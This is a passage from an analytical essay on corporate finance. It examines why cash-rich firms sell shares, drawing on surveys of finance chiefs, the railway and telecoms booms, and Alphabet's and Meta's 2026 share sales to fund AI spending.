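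If the answers are sincere, few managers knowingly sell overpriced shares. Yet 63% of those considering a sale said that a recent price rise mattered. A price rise can matter even to managers who think their shares are underpriced. Suppose the laundry's managers think a share is worth $12, and the price rises from $8 to $11. They still think the shares are cheap, but selling now costs the old holders much less than it would have before. Similarly, in *Equity Issues and Stock Price Dynamics*, managers who think their shares are underpriced wait for the price to recover.

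If the managers are wrong about the $12, investors who buy the new shares may do badly. That would fit Ritter's suspicion that managers who sell shares before a slump are often as over-optimistic as their investors.

These beliefs make it more puzzling when a cash-rich firm sells shares. A finance chief who sells despite having cash and willing lenders either belongs to the minority who think the share price is fair or high, or has a strong reason to preserve the firm's cash and ability to borrow.

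### Cash, credit lines and room to borrow

In a 1999 survey, 59% of finance chiefs called financial flexibility important in deciding how much to borrow, making it the top answer on debt. Most firms use the term to mean unused borrowing capacity. Four firms wrote in that they kept their interest bills low so that they wouldn't have to shrink the business in a downturn.

Graham repeated many of the questions in March 2019 and March 2020, before the AI boom. By then 87% of large firms called flexibility important, up from 60%. He asked those who valued it to choose up to three reasons. Among large firms:

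- 68% wanted to be able to take up investment opportunities;
- 61% wanted access to the long-term debt market;
- 53% wanted to avoid financial distress in a downturn;
- 16% wanted to keep a large cash balance;
- 8% wanted access to the stock market.

These answers fit the idea that firms protect their ability to borrow better than the idea that they want cash for its own sake. They don't show that a firm would sell shares to protect that ability, although Graham found that finance chiefs gave more weight than in 1999 to using share sales to rebalance debt and equity. The proportion of large firms calling the tax advantage of debt important also fell from 60% to 24%, which makes sense after the top federal tax rate on company profits dropped from 35% to 21%.

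Graham's results on planning for disaster fit poorly with the insurance explanation. He asked finance chiefs how they prepare for their worst-case scenario and what more they would do if it happened. Their preparations included building up cash, reducing debt and keeping a credit line undrawn. They listed selling shares only among the things they would do once the worst had happened. In Bolton, Chen and Wang's model, a sensible firm instead sells shares while times are good. Graham doesn't say how many firms gave each answer, so his results show how some finance chiefs think but not how common the view is.

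The finance chiefs also said that their companies' plans were reliable only about two years ahead. That is a reason to want a reserve, but it also makes the right size hard to judge. A finance chief who sold shares in 2026 to cover a shortage in 2030 would be relying on a forecast that most of the profession wouldn't trust.

Lins, Servaes and Tufano (2010), in *What drives corporate liquidity?*, asked finance chiefs in 29 countries why they hold spare cash (cash beyond what the business needs to operate) and why they arrange credit lines (a bank's promise to lend up to a set amount when asked). The finance chiefs said spare cash was for bad times and credit lines were for opportunities in good times. Lins and colleagues reported that credit lines came to about 15% of assets and spare cash to only about 2%.

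By that logic, a firm preparing for more AI spending would arrange a larger credit line, and one that sold shares and banked the money would be preparing for trouble. The distinction is less clear for a firm whose opportunity will take years to pay off, because it would have to repay anything it drew from a credit line.

### Going public

Companies selling shares to the public for the first time are usually much smaller and shorter of cash than Alphabet, but their finance chiefs face some of the same choices. Brau and Fawcett (2006), in *Initial Public Offerings*, surveyed 336 of these finance chiefs. Their main motive for going public was to make acquisitions, which listed shares can help pay for. They said they timed the sale by the state of the whole market. They thought a record of good earnings was the best signal to investors, followed by the reputation of the banks handling the sale.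 So they believe a respected outsider can vouch for a share price, even if they don't see the sale itself as good news.

In the same year, Brau, Ryan and DeGraw (2006), in *Initial Public Offerings*, reported on 438 finance chiefs whose main reasons for going public were to raise money for growth and to make the shares easier to trade. The two surveys produced different top answers, perhaps because they offered different lists of reasons or reached different firms. Brau and colleagues also found that the answers were much the same before and after the internet bubble burst. Finance chiefs may have steady reasons for going public, or they may give the standard ones whatever the market is doing.

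Firms' share sales match what finance chiefs say about timing. Alti (2006), in *How Persistent Is the Impact of Market Timing on Capital Structure?*, found that companies that went public in hot markets sold substantially more stock than those that did so in cold ones. This doesn't prove that hot-market shares are overpriced, because in Pástor and Veronesi's model firms also wait for good conditions but sell at a fair price.

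### How far to believe the answers

Most firms that received Graham and Harvey's questionnaire did not reply. To check whether those firms were different, Graham and Harvey compared replies that arrived on time with those that came only after a reminder. The two groups differed significantly on eight of 88 questions, when chance would produce about four. That is reassuring, though a firm that answers late may still differ from one that never answers. The firms that replied also had lower price-earnings ratios than comparable listed companies, about 17 against 20, so the survey may slightly underrepresent the firms most tempted to sell expensive shares.

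Managers may not tell the truth even in anonymous surveys. Hardly any finance chiefs said they used debt to stop managers from wasting money, and Graham and Harvey accept that managers might be unwilling to admit it. Managers might also be unwilling to admit selling overpriced shares to the public. But most finance chiefs admitted that they consider the share price, so embarrassment can't be distorting the answers completely.

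A bigger problem may be that finance chiefs repeat textbook reasons. About half of those considering a share sale said they wanted to keep to a target debt ratio, as the trade-off theory taught in business schools recommends. Yet Fu and Smith found that roughly 80% of share sales moved the firm away from its estimated target. Measurement may explain part of the gap, since researchers usually compare debt with assets, while Graham found that finance chiefs more often compare it with yearly earnings, as S&P does. But it is unlikely to explain all of it.

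The answers fit the accounts better on other points. Few finance chiefs said they would sell shares because they had run out of other funds, and most sellers do have room to borrow. Share prices also tend to rise strongly in the year before a sale, as expected if a recent rise matters. The answers and the accounts differ more on the need for cash. Only 30% said it mattered whether recent profits had covered the firm's needs, while DeAngelo and colleagues' tests suggest that between 40% and 63% of sellers needed outside money. But the question was about recent profits, and a firm can be profitable today and still expect a shortage of cash next year.

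Asking managers about their actions can reveal more than asking about their motives. Graham and Harvey recall that when the economist George Stigler asked managers whether their firms maximised profits, they generally said no and talked about looking after employees and being good citizens. He then asked whether they could increase profits by raising or lowering their prices. They said no again, as managers who were already maximising profits would. A cash-rich firm could similarly be asked whether it would have sold the shares at a price 20% lower, and what it would have cut if it hadn't sold them. It was probably not timing the market if it would have sold at the lower price, and it did not need the money if it would have cut nothing.

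## Earlier investment booms: railways, telecoms and the internet

A finance chief can only guess what the firm would have cut if it hadn't sold shares. In earlier investment booms, funding stopped after some firms had already raised money. The best documented are the British railway boom of the 1840s and the American telecoms and internet boom of the late 1990s.

### Railway shares bought in instalments

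Britain had about sixty railways before 1843. In 1845 alone, *The Times* counted 1,238 new railway projects, many of which never got permission to build. Campbell (2010) collected the daily prices of the railway shares listed in London from 1843 to 1850 for *Leveraging the British Railway Mania*. Most of the new companies sold partly paid shares, for which buyers put down a small deposit and promised to pay the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on.

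Suppose the laundry sells a $100 share for $10 down. If investors then value a fully paid share at $110, the partly paid one is worth $20, so a 10% rise has doubled the buyer's money. If they value a fully paid share at $90, hers is worth nothing, and she may still owe $90. In 1845 the average new railway share gained 107% on its first day of trading, after allowing for movements in the wider market. Campbell estimates that the gain would have been about 7% if buyers had paid in full.

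By the end of that year, 186 new railways had listed shares with a total face value of £158 million, but investors had paid in only £15.6 million, enough to build fewer than 19 of them. The companies had sold their shares early but had not yet received most of the money.

Most of the calls came between 1846 and 1848, when railway building took up 4.7% to 6.7% of national output each year. A shareholder without the cash could pay late with interest, abandon the share, or sell assets. Many sold railway shares, and *The Economist* described "constantly an increasing number of sellers, and a constantly diminishing number of buyers." Campbell (2011), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, looked at 971 calls and found that the share being called fell 9.7% relative to other railway shares in the week of the call. Over the five weeks around the call the fall was only 4.7%, and Campbell concludes that part of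 the drop was temporary.

Some shareholders forfeited their shares instead of paying calls, which made sense if, for example, a $20 call would leave them with a share worth $15. Where forfeiting made sense, investors had still not paid 19% of the money four months after it was due, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. One early railway had lost two-thirds of its 12,000 shares before it started building. In October 1848, several of the leading railways announced that they would drop much of their planned construction.

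Like the railways' share issues, Meta's forward sale fixes the price first and brings in the cash later. But the public has already paid in full for those shares, so Meta is relying on a few banks for the cash rather than on thousands of stretched households, as the railways did.

### Railways that already had a profitable business

The established railways are a closer match for Alphabet than the new ones, because they already had profitable lines when they expanded. Their shareholders did badly. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) reports that railway shares had fallen 66% from their peak by April 1850. Dividends fell from 7.0% of paid-in capital in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850.

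Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, attributes the railways' poor returns to high costs and low revenues. Promoters had promised lines that would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. The lines cost 50% to 100% more and mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500. Yearly revenue, before paying for coal and staff, was therefore between 2.5% and 5% of the cost instead of the promised 10%.

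Campbell and Turner nevertheless defend the managers. They used railway timetables to work out how easily passengers could have avoided each stretch of line, and found that the established companies would have faced more competition than they actually did if they had not expanded and rivals had built the new lines instead. The companies with the routes most exposed to competition built the most, and in 1850 the larger networks earned higher returns on their capital. The companies were in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would have been better off if none had built, but each was better off building once the others did.

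The evidence on returns is weaker than the evidence on competition. It covers only 17 companies, and a well-run railway may have both grown faster and earned more. Campbell and Turner also cite an estimate that in 1850 the York and North Midland earned 10.1% on its old network and −0.3% on the part it added during the boom. The company stayed profitable because of its old lines, but the new ones reduced its shareholders' dividends.

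Raising money early paid off for the previous generation of railways, promoted in a smaller boom in 1836 and 1837. According to Odlyzko, investors came to see those lines as a success. But they had also taken the best routes, and the districts that first got a station between 1843 and 1850 had far fewer people. This makes it hard to separate the benefit of raising money early from that of getting the best routes.

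Researchers disagree about whether railway promoters sold overpriced shares. Campbell calculates that at the 1845 peak, new railways would have had to pay dividends of about 5.3% of paid-in capital for their shares to yield as much as other companies' shares. Established railways were paying up to 7.2%, so the price looked reasonable, but the new railways eventually paid 4.6% at best. Campbell's calculation relies on boom-time dividends being a fair guide to the future, although *The Times* and *The Economist* were already warning in 1845 that so much building would end badly.

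### Who borrowed and who sold shares in the 1990s

*Financing of Publicly-Traded "New Economy" Firms in the United States* (Antoniewicz, 2001) covers how American technology and telecoms companies raised money between 1995 and 2000. Antoniewicz, a Federal Reserve economist, separated firms with strong credit ratings from those with weak ratings or none, but counted large, profitable computer firms with little debt as strong. The table adds up the yearly figures. A negative number means the firms spent more on share buybacks and cash takeovers than they raised by selling shares.

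| Firms, 1995–2000 | Net share sales | Net borrowing | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak telecoms | $27 billion | $93 billion | $101 billion |
| Strong telecoms | −$63 billion | $122 billion | $342 billion |
| 35 internet firms | $7 billion | $11 billion | $8 billion |
| Strong computer and chip firms | −$113 billion | $27 billion | $127 billion |

The weak telecoms got more than three-quarters of their outside money from lenders. They raised money at an annual rate of $45 billion in the first half of 2000 and $2 billion in the second half, yet their capital expenditure rose slightly. By the middle of 2000 they had built up a reserve of $39 billion in cash and similar assets, but they owed $116 billion. The reserve fell to $31 billion by the end of the year, and Antoniewicz estimated that in the worst case it would last about two more quarters. The worst case was a harsh assumption,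 since they had used only $8 billion in the previous six months, but companies were already failing. Defaults on telecoms junk bonds rose from $0.4 billion in 1998 to $5.8 billion in 2000.

According to the Richmond Fed, traffic grew more slowly than capacity, and the long-distance carriers slashed their prices to win customers. Many then earned too little to cover their running costs and repay what they had borrowed to build their networks. Raising money earlier might have helped them through a bad year, but it would not have brought them more traffic.

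PSINet, an internet service provider, had $3.6 billion of debt and $520 million of cash in early 2001, when it announced that it was about to file for bankruptcy. Level 3, which built a national fibre network, had also borrowed heavily, but it survived. According to Datamation, a trade publication, it used money from Warren Buffett of Berkshire Hathaway to buy failed rivals' assets cheaply. The money arrived in 2002, two years after the crash began, so Level 3 survived partly because it found a rich and well-informed investor late. Selling shares early makes a firm less dependent on finding such an investor after a crash.

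Telecoms companies with steady profits fared best in the bust. The Dallas Fed's *Is Telecom Disconnected or Just on Hold?* reports that long-distance companies' share prices fell 65% between March 2000 and September 2001, and that the "Baby Bells", the regional companies that ran most local phone lines, were the least hurt of the service providers.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to Alphabet. Strong computer and chip firms such as Microsoft, Cisco and Intel had plenty of cash and very expensive shares, and they bought back their own shares. Their spending peaked at a rate of $39 billion a year in the first half of 2000, when share prices also peaked. If cash-rich managers were good at spotting overpriced shares, they should have sold some then. Few of these firms did, which fits Graham's finding that most finance chiefs thought their shares were undervalued even during the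 internet bubble.

### Amazon's bonds

In February 2000, a month before the technology market peaked, Amazon sold €690 million of convertible bonds, worth about $680 million. Investors then lost interest in internet companies, and none of the internet firms that Antoniewicz followed sold shares to the public in the second half of 2000.

Amazon reported $1.1 billion of cash and securities at the end of 2000. Without the bonds, it would have had a little over $400 million, and that was when a retailer's cash is at its highest, just after Christmas and before it pays its suppliers. Amazon was still losing money. It might have survived without the bonds by cutting back sooner, but with very little room for error.

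Writers often cite Amazon as proof that firms should raise money while they can. It is a good example of raising money as insurance, but unlike a cash-rich firm with a profitable business, Amazon was losing money and expected to need more. It also borrowed instead of selling shares. By early 2001 it owed $2.1 billion, and analysts were asking how long it could keep paying the interest. Selling shares before their price fell by about 80% in 2000 would have raised the same cash with nothing to repay.

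### Money and the research boom

American technology companies greatly increased their research spending in the 1990s. In *Financing Innovation and Growth*, Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009) asked how much of this was due to money becoming easier to get. They estimated how each firm's research spending depended on its past spending, its cash flow and the money it raised from selling shares. Cash flow and share sales both had a significant effect for young firms, but neither did for mature firms.

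They then used the estimates to judge the effect on the whole economy. Suppose young firms spend 20 cents more on research for each extra dollar they get from cash flow or share sales. If that money grows by $50 billion, their research spending grows by $10 billion. If total research spending has grown by $15 billion, the extra money accounts for two-thirds of the increase. Using their actual figures, Brown and colleagues conclude that the extra money can explain most of the boom.

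Good prospects could raise both share sales and research, even if the money had no effect on research. Comparing young firms with mature ones partly addresses this problem because the internet improved the prospects of both, but young firms may have had more to gain.

By the same logic, research should fall when the money stops. Share sales by weaker computer and chip firms fell from an annual rate of $44 billion in the first half of 2000 to $13 billion in the second, a drop that young firms would have felt most. Mature firms' research did not depend on such money, but in the 1990s those firms could usually pay for research out of their own cash flow. The AI companies' spending has grown too large for that, so the study can't show how mature firms such as Alphabet behave when their cash flow falls short.

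### The firms nobody writes about

Amazon and Level 3 are famous partly because they survived. PBS's *Boom and Bust* described Winstar, a provider of high-speed internet access, as one of hundreds of telecoms failures. Few people study how the failed firms raised their money, but many of them raised huge amounts early.

Suppose forty firms build networks, and twenty of them raise extra money before the crash. Six of those twenty survive, along with three of the others. Anyone who studies only the nine survivors will find that two-thirds of them raised money early, and may conclude that this was why they survived, without seeing that fourteen of the twenty early fundraisers failed.

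In this example the early fundraisers still survived twice as often, 30% against 15%. Even that comparison probably overstates the benefit of raising money early, because investors most readily fund the firms that already look strongest. To measure the effect properly, a researcher would need to compare similar firms that raised money at different times only by luck, for instance because one had scheduled its bond sale for February 2000 and the other for June.

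### Comparing the AI boom

In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees estimated in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, that AI investment had risen by about 1% of American output, half the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. That estimate soon became outdated. S&P assumes that the six largest AI spenders will spend more than $7 trillion over five years, or about $1.4 trillion a year. That would be more than 4% of current American output, though some of the money will go abroad.

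Aldasoro and colleagues expected the AI companies to move from cash flow to debt. They thought selling shares might be neither timely nor cost-effective, because AI share prices were volatile and firms could sell new shares only in brief windows. But brief windows also give firms a reason to sell while they can, and Alphabet sold new shares five months later.

They also found that private lenders charged AI companies about the same as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate for AI companies and 6.1 for the others, while share prices implied enormous future profits. They infer that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits. Both prices could be right, though. A lender gets the same repayment whether the borrower does well or extremely well, so a small chance of enormous profits raises the share price but not the interest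 rate. The average loan in their data was only $169 million, so these borrowers were very different from Alphabet.

The economist Mark Zandi says in Quartz (2026) that internet companies in the 1990s relied on shares and venture capital, while telecoms companies borrowed. That is broadly right, although the internet firms in Antoniewicz's sample raised more from bonds than from public share sales, mostly because of Amazon and PSINet. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) compares AI data centres to the fibre networks, which carried too little traffic to cover their costs, but also to cloud computing, where the leading firms' heavy spending was supported by durable profits.

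High share prices alone can't explain why cash-rich firms sell shares, because prices were also high in 2000, when cash-rich firms were buying back their own shares. Those firms could afford to. The strong computer and chip firms together spent $127 billion on plant and equipment in six years, while their cash reserves almost tripled. Alphabet planned to spend $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026 alone. The clearest difference between the two booms is how much of their own cash the firms needed for investment, though two booms are too few to prove anything, and managers may have learned from the buybacks of 2000.

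## The 2026 share sales by Alphabet and Meta

When Alphabet and Meta sold new shares in 2026, their cash flow no longer covered their investment, unlike that of the strong technology firms of 2000. Alphabet launched its sale on 1 June, during the quarter in which its free cash flow turned negative. Meta launched its sale on 26 October, five days after reporting that its free cash flow had also turned negative. Both companies still had large cash reserves, so neither was in trouble.

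### What they sold

| Sale | Amount | Price | When the company gets the cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, ordinary shares to the public | $20.7 billion | set by the banks' sale | June 2026 |
| Alphabet, mandatory convertibles | $19.3 billion | | June 2026 |
| Alphabet, ordinary shares to Berkshire Hathaway | $10 billion | about $350 | June 2026 |
| Alphabet, at-the-market programme | up to $40 billion | market price | gradually, from the third quarter of 2026 |
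| Meta, ordinary shares by forward sale | $25 billion | $625 | by 19 November 2027 |
| Meta, mandatory convertibles | $12.5 billion | | at closing |
| Meta, proposed programme of non-voting shares | up to $60 billion | no terms yet | 2027 at the earliest |

Alphabet's $80 billion plan grew to $84.75 billion when the banks set the prices, and to $90 billion when they used their options to buy more, according to Cleary Gottlieb. Only $50 billion of the total was a plain sale of new securities, and Alphabet spent some of that on the capped calls. The other $40 billion is the at-the-market programme, which Alphabet said it would use mainly to change how it pays the tax due when employees receive their shares.

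Suppose a laundry employee is due ten shares worth $10 each and owes $40 of tax on them. Companies commonly hand over six shares, withhold four and pay the tax from their own cash. Alphabet's change appears to replace that cash with money from selling new shares. A laundry making the same change would still hand over six shares, but it would sell four new ones to pay the tax. The employee gets the same either way, but the laundry ends up with $40 more in cash and four more shares outstanding.

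So the programme leaves Alphabet with more cash, even if none of the money goes directly into data centres. It is more like cancelling a buyback than raising money for a project. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter, presumably through this programme, and bought none back. At that pace, Alphabet would use up the programme's $40 billion by mid-2027.

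Meta's headline figures are even further from the money it received. *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) added a proposed $60 billion programme to the $35 billion that Meta launched that day, its first new stock since 2013. Meta then enlarged the forward sale, which took the total to $97.5 billion in *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund AI Expansion* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Meta had agreed no terms for the $60 billion programme and did not expect to start it before the first quarter of 2027, according to *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (EconoTimes, 2026). The forward sale brings in nothing until Meta delivers the shares.

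The convertibles were therefore the only part of the sale that brought Meta cash immediately. They raised $12.5 billion, and Meta gave the banks an option on 15% more, which would bring in up to another $1.9 billion. At its third-quarter rate of capital expenditure, Meta would spend $12.5 billion in less than five weeks. The convertibles and forward sale together only slightly exceed its capital expenditure for that quarter, $34.9 billion. Alphabet's $50 billion roughly matches its own third-quarter capital expenditure, $51.4 billion.

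### How long the cash would have lasted

Under the run-out-of-cash test, a seller needed the money if, without the sale, it would have had no cash left at the end of its first full financial year afterwards. For both companies that year ends in December 2027, so applying the test at the end of 2026 requires a forecast. The table below starts from Alphabet's last balance sheet before its sale and Meta's at the end of June. It assumes no borrowing, share sales, buybacks or acquisitions after those dates.

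The other assumptions are:

- Alphabet's operating cash flow runs at $42 billion a quarter for the rest of 2026, its average over the first nine months. Its capital expenditure in the fourth quarter is $68 billion, the middle of the range that Rijo calculates it needs to meet its plan for the year.
- Meta's operating cash flow in the fourth quarter matches the third. Its capital expenditure is $47 billion, which would put the year near the middle of its forecast if spending in the first quarter lay midway between the quarters on either side.
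- Capital expenditure rises 50% in 2027. Melissa Otto of S&P Global expects industry spending to go from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion, as Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports.
- Operating cash flow rises 13% in 2027, the rate at which Alphabet's grew over the first nine months of 2026.
- Alphabet pays dividends of about $10 billion a year and, without its at-the-market programme, $40 billion of employees' taxes by the end of 2027. Meta keeps paying Meta (2026)'s second-quarter dividend of $1.35 billion.

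| Billions of dollars | Alphabet, from 31 March 2026 | Meta, from 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt at the start | 81 | 84 |
| Cash and securities at the start | 127 | 90 |
| Operating cash flow, rest of 2026 | +127 | +66 |
| Capital expenditure, rest of 2026 | −164 | −82 |
| Dividends, rest of 2026 | −8 | −3 |
| Taxes on employee stock, rest of 2026 | −25 | not counted |
| **Cash at the end of 2026** | **57** | **71** |
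| Operating cash flow, 2027 | +192 | +148 |
| Capital expenditure, 2027 | −300 | −210 |
| Dividends, 2027 | −10 | −5 |
| Taxes on employee stock, 2027 | −15 | not counted |
| **Cash at the end of 2027** | **−76** | **4** |

Neither company needed outside money to get through 2026. On these assumptions, Alphabet runs out of cash during 2027, and Meta ends that year with almost none. Meta also pays taxes on employee stock, so its cash position is probably worse than the table shows.

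Whether Alphabet and Meta needed to raise money depends almost entirely on how much they spend in 2027. If capital expenditure stayed at its 2026 level, Alphabet would end 2027 with about $24 billion and Meta with $74 billion, and neither would have needed to raise anything. Alphabet told investors in June to expect a significant increase in 2027. Meta said heavy investment would continue but gave no figure, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

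The test also assumes that the firm would have had the same plans without the money, and DeAngelo and colleagues' results showed why that matters. A company with $50 billion of new cash may well build more. But Alphabet set out its 2026 spending before the sale, and Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that by the end of September Alphabet had $1.08 trillion of commitments running past 2031. Many of these overlap with the capital expenditure in the table, and Alphabet may have signed some of them because it had raised the money. Still, they make it hard to argue that most of the spending depended on the sale.

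Projections based on Alphabet's third quarter may also overstate its future cash shortfall. Operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier to $42.3 billion, although operating income rose 30%. Rijo traces much of the gap to $17.4 billion tied up in items such as inventory, unpaid customer bills and taxes. Inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months, at a time when Alphabet had begun selling complete systems of its own AI chips. If the $17.4 billion had not been tied up, operating cash flow would have been about $60 billion, and free cash flow would have been $8 billion instead of minus $9.1 billion. With operating cash flow of $60 billion a quarter throughout 2027, Alphabet's shortfall at the end of the year would be about $28 billion instead of $76 billion.

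Meta's immediate cash shortfall was small. Riley (2026), in *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares*, reports third-quarter operating cash flow of $32.79 billion and capital expenditure of $34.91 billion, which left free cash flow at minus $2.12 billion. That was hardly a reason to sell shares when Meta had $90 billion of cash and securities. Its balance sheets look less comfortable. At the end of 2025 it had $81.6 billion of cash and securities and $58.7 billion of long-term debt (Meta, 2026). Six months later its debt had risen by $25 billion and its cash and securities by less than $9 billion. Without the new debt, they would have fallen by about $16 billion.

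Meta also has legal bills that are not included in the table. In August it agreed to pay state attorneys general about $18 billion over ten years to settle claims about teenagers' mental health. On the day Meta reported its third-quarter results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal the order, but if it lost and had to pay by the end of 2027, it would be about $20 billion short.

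The companies needed cash for 2027, but they did not have to sell shares to get it. If Alphabet had borrowed its whole shortfall, it would have owed $157 billion, less than one year of operating cash flow. It borrowed about $20 billion between March and June and another $28.7 billion in the third quarter, which would have cut the shortfall to about $27 billion.

### How the share prices moved

Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on the news of its sale. The company was worth about $4.5 trillion, so its market value fell by about $180 billion, or 3.6 times the $50 billion it raised in June.

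Meta's share price moved less. The $625 price was 2.7% below the close on the Friday before the announcement, according to 杨 in *Meta 250亿美元股票发行获5倍超额认购*, which puts that close at about $642. By Tuesday evening the shares were at $620, down about 3.5% in two days. Meta's third-quarter earnings imply about 2.57 billion shares, so its market value fell by about $57 billion, or 1.5 times the $37.5 billion of securities it sold.

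These are raw price changes, but the announcement return should exclude the movement of the whole market. If a share moves in line with the market, each 1% fall in the market accounts for one percentage point of its drop, or about $45 billion for Alphabet and $17 billion for Meta. Unless the market fell sharply on those days, Alphabet's fall was somewhat larger than the usual 2% to 3% for share sales, and Meta's was close to usual. Neither fall is far outside the range of price moves that ordinary news causes at such companies.

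Meta had also given investors a warning on 21 October, when it announced with its results that it would create non-voting shares. Investors took this as a sign that more share sales were coming. The stock rose in after-hours trading, then fell 5.4% the next day, a loss of around $90 billion. The New Mexico penalty can account for at most $25 billion of that. The results and the prospect of share sales probably each explain some of the rest, but nobody can tell from the price alone how much was due to each. If investors disliked the sale, the two-day reaction the following week is therefore a minimum estimate of how much.

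The large orders for the new shares are weak evidence of investors' confidence. Investors asked for about five times as many of Meta's ordinary shares as were on offer, and for several times as many convertibles. Alphabet's underwritten offering was oversubscribed too. But investors who expect to receive a fifth of what they ask for have a reason to ask for more. Meta's shares closed below the offer price the next day, so anyone who wanted the rest of their order could have bought it for less on the exchange.

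More than half of the ordinary shares Meta sold went to existing shareholders and long-term investors, and the 15 largest buyers took about 70% of the issue, or well over $1 billion each on average. When existing shareholders buy new shares, they get back part of any discount, as in a rights offering. So if the price was slightly too low, it cost Meta's existing shareholders less than the 2.7% suggests.

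Dilution can't explain the $180 billion fall in Alphabet's market value. Investors may have concluded from the sale that Alphabet would spend more on data centres than they had thought. If they expected each extra dollar to produce only 50 cents of value, they would have had to expect about $360 billion of extra spending, nearly twice Alphabet's 2026 budget. That isn't absurd, given where spending was heading, but it is a lot to infer from a share sale. It seems at least as likely that investors lowered their estimate of the value of the money already committed.

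Alphabet's shares later fell roughly twice as far on its quarterly report as they had on the news of the sale. On 28 October the company reported revenue, adjusted earnings and free cash flow below Wall Street's expectations, and said that spending would rise further. The shares fell 9.8%, or about $32, to $293.09 in after-hours trading, according to 东方财富网's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026).

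### Selling near a high, and selling below one

Alphabet seems to have timed the market well. It sold shares slightly below their all-time high, and less than five months later they were about 16% below the price Berkshire paid.

The gain was still small. If the $20.7 billion public sale took place near Berkshire's price, Alphabet sold $30.7 billion of ordinary shares at about $350, or roughly 88 million shares. At the late October price of $293, those shares were worth $25.7 billion. Selling in June instead saved the old holders about $5 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value, while they lost about $57 on each share they already owned. The convertibles add little to the gain, because their buyers bear the fall in price too but also collect a dividend.

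A lower price afterwards doesn't prove that Alphabet's managers expected it. But by June the second quarter was two-thirds over, so they knew roughly how much cash it would use, and investors didn't. It turned out to be the first of two quarters with negative free cash flow. If the shares later fell because of cash flow, the managers did have an advantage. But Alphabet had told investors its spending plan for 2026 and warned them about 2027, so they knew the direction, though not the pace.

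Meta's timing fits less well with a plan to sell at the top. Its shares had peaked in September, about a month earlier, and were well below that level by late October. They fell 5.4% in the week before the sale. Still, $625 was not a bad price, since Fortune (2026) reported the shares at $560.85 in the summer, after the second-quarter results.

Perhaps Meta couldn't sell in September. A company that sells shares must disclose anything important, and in late September Meta was about to report its first negative free cash flow of the boom. Managers often prefer to sell just after publishing results, as Meta did, because they have the fewest secrets then. But Alphabet sold two months into a quarter, which weakens this argument and suggests that a very large company can sell at most times of the year if it wants to.

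Meta's proposed programme also fits poorly with market timing. Meta would sell the largest part, up to $60 billion, in 2027 or later, at the price then. A manager convinced that the shares were overpriced in October 2026 would have tried to sell as many as possible immediately. The delay is partly because creating the non-voting shares takes until January 2027, but Meta could have sold more ordinary shares in the meantime. It enlarged its ordinary share sale by only $2.5 billion, although investors had asked for five times as much.

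Alphabet sold new shares in June and Meta did so in October, each within weeks of its free cash flow falling below zero. They sold at different points in their share price cycles, and share price as the main trigger would explain Alphabet's sale but not Meta's. However, two sales are too few to prove a rule, and Meta may have copied Alphabet.

### More demand than expected, or a wish to share the risk?

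In Stratechery's *The Google Capital Company*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks why Alphabet sold shares when it had more cash than debt and could have kept all the profits for its existing shareholders by borrowing. He thinks the simplest explanation is that Alphabet was going to borrow a lot as well, because everyone still underestimated the demand for computing. The bearish explanation is that Alphabet was unsure what its data centres would earn and wanted new shareholders to carry some of the risk. Thompson suggested that the bearish explanation might be right if no substantial borrowing followed.

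Alphabet borrowed roughly twice as fast after the share sale as before it. It sold $25 billion of bonds in August, and its new notes for the whole third quarter came to $28.7 billion. According to Cleary Gottlieb, it had raised over $85 billion of debt in the year and a half before June, or about $14 billion a quarter. By Thompson's own test, this supports the first reading.

The test is weaker than it looks, however, because a company that wanted to share risk but had far more to spend than it could raise from shareholders would both sell shares and borrow. Its owners would bear more risk than if it had only sold shares and less than if it had only borrowed. The mixture Alphabet chose is therefore better evidence. From June to September it raised about $62 billion from shares, including the at-the-market programme, and $29 billion from notes, so about two-thirds came from shareholders. But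 in the third quarter alone, 70% came from lenders. The more Alphabet relies on bonds in future, the more its June sale will look like a one-off addition to the company's cushion.

Both readings can be true. Demand can be larger than investors think while the return on meeting it is still uncertain, because a customer who wants computing today may not want it in 2031, or may not pay as much for it.

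Alphabet told investors in June that customers wanted more than it could supply. Google Cloud, its business of renting out computing, had signed contracts worth $462 billion that it had yet to fulfil, nearly double the figure three months before. Cloud revenue was $20 billion in the first quarter, 63% more than a year earlier. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that it doubled from a year earlier to $31 billion in the third quarter. Alphabet also raised its spending plan for 2026. Rijo's calculated fourth-quarter figures imply a total of $195 billion to $205 billion, up from the $180 billion to $190 billion that Alphabet announced in June.

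So the managers' claim about demand held up over the next five months. But part of the growth came from selling chip systems, which brings in money once, whereas renting out computing brings it in for years. Alphabet expected a little over half of the $462 billion, about $235 billion, to become revenue within two years, while its capital expenditure for 2026 and 2027 would come to about $500 billion on the assumptions in the cash table. The comparison shows that Alphabet was building well beyond its signed contracts, and a cautious manager could reasonably want to fund some of that with shareholders' money. It doesn't show that the spending will lose money, because Google's own products use some of the data centres and the buildings will last much longer than two years.

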